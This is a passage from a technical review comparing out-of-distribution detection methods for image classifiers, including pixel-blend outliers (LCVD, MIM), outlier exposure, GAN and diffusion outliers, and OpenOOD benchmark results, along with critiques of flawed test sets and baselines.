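| ReAct | 79.8% → 83.1% | 93.1% → 97.4% | 78.5% → 82.1% |
| GradNorm | 80.3% → 83.6% | 94.2% → 97.4% | 76.1% → 81.5% |

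Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 2.6 to 5.8 points in all 18 comparisons. This is the strongest evidence for LCVD in the paper, because each comparison uses the same detector and changes only the training.

The table also shows that a better detection score can improve results without any outliers. On Mini-ImageNet, applying ReAct to the untreated network gave 78.5%, practically the same as LCVD with MSP, and combining ReAct with LCVD added another 3.6 points. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm on the untreated network gave 80.3%, slightly more than the best competing training method. Someone choosing between blends and a GAN should therefore try a different score first, since this requires no retraining.

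### Birds and dogs among the outliers

Three of the eight OOD datasets consist entirely of birds, dogs, or cats and dogs, which are all classes in CIFAR-10. If OOD means having a label outside the training set, these pictures are not OOD. A network that confidently labels a photo of a terrier "dog" is correct, but the test counts its confidence as an error.

The effect on the average is large. A detector would average 81.3% if it perfectly separated the other five datasets (100% on each) and treated birds, cats and dogs exactly like those in CIFAR-10 (50% on each of the remaining three). LCVD's average of 82.4% is higher, so it must partly reflect differences in picture style, such as cropping and background, between CIFAR-10 and the other collections. COCO also contains many photographs of cars, aircraft and other known classes.

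The comparison between methods is still somewhat useful because all of them were given the same test. However, it may favour methods that make a network less confident about unusual pictures of known classes, which is a drawback in ordinary use. The SVHN column is less prone to this problem because none of the eight datasets consists of house numbers, and LCVD's lead there is the smallest of the three.

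### Near and far outliers

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues also reported scores on one near and one far dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| JCL | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| JEM | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| OE with noise-distorted images | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| SSD | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| LCVD | 89.8% | 98.2% |

LCVD beat the next-best method by 0.5 points on near outliers and 1.4 points on far ones. The paper gives average relative improvements of 4.91% for near and 3.59% for far, but recalculating them from the scores gives about 3.5% and 4.9%, so the two figures appear to be swapped. The order matters because Zhao and colleagues argue that some blends lie near the training data and so help with near outliers, while the scores show a larger benefit on far ones.

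They also depart from the standard definitions by describing near outliers as a covariate shift and far outliers as a semantic shift. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, so both test sets are semantic shifts under the standard definition.

LCVD kept classification accuracy close to that of the untreated network on CIFAR-10 and raised it slightly on Mini-ImageNet. CSI and mixup improved accuracy, and the remaining methods reduced it. Mixup is thus useful for its original purpose, even though it didn't help detection in this study.

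### Noise, GAN images and real photographs

Zhao and colleagues gave OE and POEM noise-distorted images instead of real outliers, citing Hendrycks and colleagues for this choice. But Hendrycks and colleagues had tried such images in 2018 and found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. OE's scores in the LCVD table fit that finding, as they are slightly below the untreated network's on all three training sets. LCVD's lead over OE therefore doesn't show that blends are better than real outliers.

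With real outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues obtained large gains. These are average AUROC scores over ten runs, using MSP:

| Training set | Before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |

They also compared real outliers with images from the GAN of Lee and colleagues. They first trained a classifier together with the GAN, then fine-tuned the same classifier on real outliers:

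| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| With GAN images | 89.6% | 37.3% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| GAN images, then real outliers | 97.2% | 11.8% | 77.9% | 49.0% |

The GAN raised AUROC by about two points, but on CIFAR-10 it worsened FPR95, which here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers. Real outliers raised AUROC by another 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 points on CIFAR-100.

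These GAN results are weaker than those of Lee and colleagues, who tuned their settings using images from each OOD dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and used one network for every test, which is closer to how a detector is used on unknown inputs. Better settings might have improved the GAN's results. Hendrycks and colleagues left TinyImageNet and Places365 out of this comparison because the GAN could not reliably generate such images.

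Another experiment showed that a generative network can fail to detect unfamiliar images. PixelCNN++ estimates how likely an image is, one pixel at a time. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Used as a detector, it had an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, far below chance. Training it with real outliers raised this to 75.8%. A generator that learns which images are likely may therefore be unreliable for choosing useful outliers.

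The variety of real outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how many of the flagged images are really OOD. AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Their experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and limiting the outliers to 50,000 pictures made hardly any difference to detection.

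This may be a weakness of blends, which are almost unlimited in number but resemble one another more as $M$ grows.

### MIM and the resized test images

MIM, the one-epoch method of Choi and Na, improved detection more than LCVD did. It raised a WideResNet-40-2's average AUROC over seven OOD datasets from 91.3% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100, but it lowered classification accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

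On CIFAR-100, the size of the gain depended heavily on the test images. The last two columns below show results for detectors that use the untreated network's features. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) compares an image's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole.

| OOD images | MSP | MIM | Gain, points | Mahalanobis | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
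| TinyImageNet, resized | 74.64% | 91.71% | 17.07 | 93.30% | 89.75% |
| LSUN, resized | 75.37% | 91.49% | 16.12 | 94.43% | 92.20% |
| Textures | 73.56% | 86.03% | 12.47 | 89.93% | 86.71% |
| LSUN, cropped | 85.58% | 96.73% | 11.15 | 52.03% | 85.43% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 86.32% | 96.67% | 10.35 | 55.95% | 87.37% |
| SVHN | 71.37% | 79.36% | 7.99 | 85.68% | 80.21% |
| Places365 | 73.91% | 74.09% | 0.18 | 63.93% | 78.59% |
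| Average | 77.25% | 88.01% | 10.76 | 76.46% | 85.75% |

The two largest gains were on datasets of resized images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, excluded both datasets from their benchmark because obvious artefacts in the images make detection trivial. The Mahalanobis detector's scores support this concern. It scored above 93% on the resized images but close to chance on cropped images from the same two collections, so the preparation of the images must have affected its score more than their subject did.

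MIM may make a network especially sensitive to such artefacts. It rotates and shifts its blends, and recalculating the pixel values can leave jagged edges. Badly resized photographs can have similar edges, so a network that learns from the blends to treat jagged edges as a sign of an outlier might also flag the resized test images. Choi and Na don't test this explanation, but they could resize the original photographs with a smoother method and measure the AUROC again.

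Resizing artefacts can't account for the whole improvement. Without the two resized datasets, the average gain on CIFAR-100 is still 8.4 points. On the three datasets that also appear in *OpenOOD v1.5* (SVHN, Textures and Places365), the average gain is 6.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on CIFAR-10.

On those three datasets, however, MIM no longer has the best score for CIFAR-100. It averages 79.8%, compared with 81.8% for RMD on the untreated network. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the usual pattern, reaches 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, MIM still leads with 94.9%, compared with 92.6% for RMD and 91.7% for ViM. MIM is clearly better than MSP alone, but its advantage over other detectors depends on the test images.

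### The comparison between MIM and outlier exposure

Choi and Na also compared MIM with outlier exposure (OE). On CIFAR-10, OE was slightly better, at 98.2% compared with 97.0%. On CIFAR-100, MIM appeared to be better by 16 points, at 88.0% compared with 71.8%.

The second result is weak evidence against real outliers. OE lowered the CIFAR-100 network's score by more than five points, from 77.3%. On resized TinyImageNet images, the network with OE scored only 53.6%, close to guessing. In contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues gained 14.8 points from OE on CIFAR-100, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that it helped. The network in the MIM comparison may have been trained on unsuitable outliers or with poor settings. The MIM paper doesn't name the outliers it used.

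Another CIFAR-100 baseline looks wrong. Choi and Na report an average AUROC of 67.3% for the energy score and 81.9% for the largest logit. The largest logit usually dominates the energy score, so the two tend to perform alike. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the energy score reached 80.91% on near outliers for CIFAR-100, and the largest logit reached 81.05%.

These doubts concern the competing methods, not MIM's improvement over MSP. There is reasonably strong evidence that a single epoch of training on blended images helps an ordinary classifier. The claim that MIM beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 needs an independent test with a working outlier exposure baseline.

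### A shared benchmark

Most of the results above come from papers that compare their own method with others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues created a common benchmark with 40 methods. It uses separate classes for training, validation and test outliers, because some training and test classes overlapped in the first version. The networks for CIFAR and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) were ResNet-18s, and each result is the average of three training runs.

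The real outliers for CIFAR came from 597 ImageNet classes, and those for ImageNet-200 from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 classes. The table shows the average AUROC on near and far OOD datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
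| Energy score | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| RMD | 89.80% | 92.20% | 80.15% | 82.92% | 82.57% | 88.06% |
| OpenGAN | 53.71% | 54.61% | 65.98% | 67.88% | 59.79% | 73.15% |
| VOS | 87.70% | 90.83% | 80.93% | 81.32% | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | 88.30% | 81.41% | 84.84% | 89.02% |

Real outliers helped most with near OOD images on CIFAR, where OE improved on MSP by 6.8 and 8.0 points. Part of this gain may come from the fact that the training outliers and one of the two near test sets, TinyImageNet, both consist of ImageNet pictures. Their classes don't overlap, but the photographs are similar in style.

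On ImageNet-200 the benefit almost disappeared. OE scored 1.5 points higher than MSP on near outliers but 1.1 points lower on far ones, even though its outlier training images came from 800 real classes. Detectors that need no outliers did better on the far datasets. ReAct reached 92.31%, and ASH, which removes many of a late layer's activations before computing the score, reached 93.90%.

The results for synthetic outliers were mixed. OpenGAN trains a GAN on the features of a trained classifier and uses the discriminator as its detector. It was worse than MSP in every column, and its far score on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across runs. VOS and NPOS both sample unlikely features. VOS stayed within 0.4 points of the energy score in five of the six columns and gained 1.6 points in the other, which suggests that its artificial features added little. NPOS did well on ImageNet-200's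 far outliers (94.49%) but scored only 79.40% on the near ones.

MixOE, which blends training images with real outliers, also scored below plain OE. On CIFAR-10, it scored 88.73% on near outliers and 91.93% on far ones, only about one point above MSP. On CIFAR-100, it scored 80.95% on near outliers, compared with 88.30% for OE. In Regmi's tests on aircraft and cars, however, MixOE beat OE. Blending may be more useful when ordinary outliers are much too easy to detect, as photographs of scenery are for an aircraft classifier.

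Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't include LCVD or MIM, so their benchmark doesn't show how averages of training images compare with the methods it covers. The benchmark's "full-spectrum" version would be a useful test of blending because it treats altered photographs of known classes, including blurred and otherwise corrupted ones, as ID images. A network that has learned to treat every low-contrast picture as an outlier would wrongly reject some of them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Choi and Na report such a test.

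### Blending at ImageNet scale

The benchmark has no ImageNet-1K results for training on outliers. Real outliers that don't overlap with the test images are hard to find, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues knew of no method that had trained on them successfully at this scale. VOS, NPOS and CSI needed more computing power than the group had.

They did test several ways of mixing images as ordinary data augmentation. AugMix blends a picture with altered copies of itself. PixMix combines training images with fractals and similar patterns. In both, as in RegMixup, the altered images count as valid training examples, not outliers. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K were:

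| Training | MSP, near | MSP, far | ASH, near | ASH, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.02% | 85.23% | 78.17% | 95.74% | 76.18% |
| RegMixup | 77.04% | 86.31% | 78.45% | 95.35% | 76.68% |
| PixMix | 76.86% | 85.63% | 78.92% | 92.17% | 77.44% |
| AugMix | 77.49% | 86.67% | 82.16% | 96.05% | 77.63% |

PixMix, RegMixup and AugMix all improved MSP slightly, but their effect depended on the detector. PixMix lowered ASH's score on far outliers by 3.6 points. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup lowered ASH's score on near outliers from 82.38% to 79.38% but raised MSP's from 83.34% to 84.13%. AugMix, which never combines different training images, was the best of the three in every column. Each ImageNet-1K result comes from a single network, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

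The choice of detector also mattered more than the blending on far outliers. Replacing MSP with ASH raised the ordinary network's score by 10.5 points, while the best of these three augmentations raised MSP's score by 1.4 points.

The starting network also affects detection. Xiong (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection*, compared two generations of ImageNet networks from the software library torchvision and found that the newer ones were more accurate but worse at OOD detection. A comparison of outlier methods can therefore mislead if the methods start from different pretrained networks, even ones with the same architecture.

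Shijo and colleagues test pixel blends more directly on ImageNet-1K, but they use the blends only to choose which logits to add to the largest one, not to train the classifier. They compare four kinds of artificial outlier on six pretrained networks and six OOD datasets. The "jigsaw" outliers are training images cut into shuffled tiles, and the VOS features come from a single Gaussian instead of one per class.

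| Outliers used to choose logits | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, largest logit only | 81.89% | 54.51% |
| VOS features | 77.18% | 59.33% |
| Jigsaw images | 85.70% | 52.47% |
| Two-image blends | 86.36% | 49.79% |
| Two-image blends and VOS features | 86.86% | 47.78% |

The two-image blends did better than either alternative on its own. They raised the AUROC on all six networks, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. VOS features did badly on two networks, including a ResNet-50d where the AUROC fell to 51.4%, but they did slightly better than blends on a Vision Transformer. Combining blends and VOS features gave a small further improvement on average.

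This use of blending leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so it can't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Shijo and colleagues found that 1,000 training images were enough to choose the logits, with an average AUROC of 86.93%. That was only slightly better than the best existing detector, ViM, which uses no artificial outliers and had an average AUROC of 86.66%, though ViM's FPR95 was worse, at 52.42%.

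The experiment shows that equal blends of two images can contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs at ImageNet scale, but training a classifier to reject such blends might not work as well. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, which gives the classifier more opportunity to learn a shortcut based on ghosting than choosing 100 of 1,000 logits does.

### Pixel averages and diffusion models

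No published experiment appears to train the same classifier on pixel averages and on diffusion-made outliers and compare the results. The closest direct comparisons use GANs. LCVD beat JCL on all three training sets, but DMR's outliers from StyleGAN-XL beat MIM's blends on both CIFAR sets.

An indirect comparison favours diffusion. On CIFAR-100, MIM improved on MSP by 10.8 points, while the diffusion methods Dream-OOD, GOOD and BOOD improved on it by 13.7, 18.2 and 21.0 points in their own tests. The MSP baselines were similar, at 77.3% for MIM and 76.5% for the diffusion methods, but the OOD datasets differed. Two of MIM's largest gains also came from the resized images that *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes.

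The methods also differ in training and detection. MIM scores images with MSP after one epoch of fine-tuning, while BOOD also trains a three-layer network as its detector, so some of BOOD's advantage could come from the extra network or the longer training. A fair test would train one copy of a classifier with blends and another with the same number of diffusion images, using the same loss, training time and detector, and score both on OpenOOD's near and far datasets.

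The ranking could also change with the type of image. *RODEO* (2025) describes an attempt to make outliers with Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth, a technique for adapting a text-to-image model to a particular subject. This approach worked well on natural images and faces but poorly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the generated pictures were very different from the training data, probably because the generator had learned mostly from natural photographs and portraits. Gao and colleagues also note that GOOD depends on what its diffusion model has learned, which may limit the variety of its outliers.

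Averages of training images don't have this problem, because they are made from the dataset itself. That could make them more useful for specialised images such as medical scans, but Zhao and colleagues and Choi and Na tested only ordinary photographs and house numbers.
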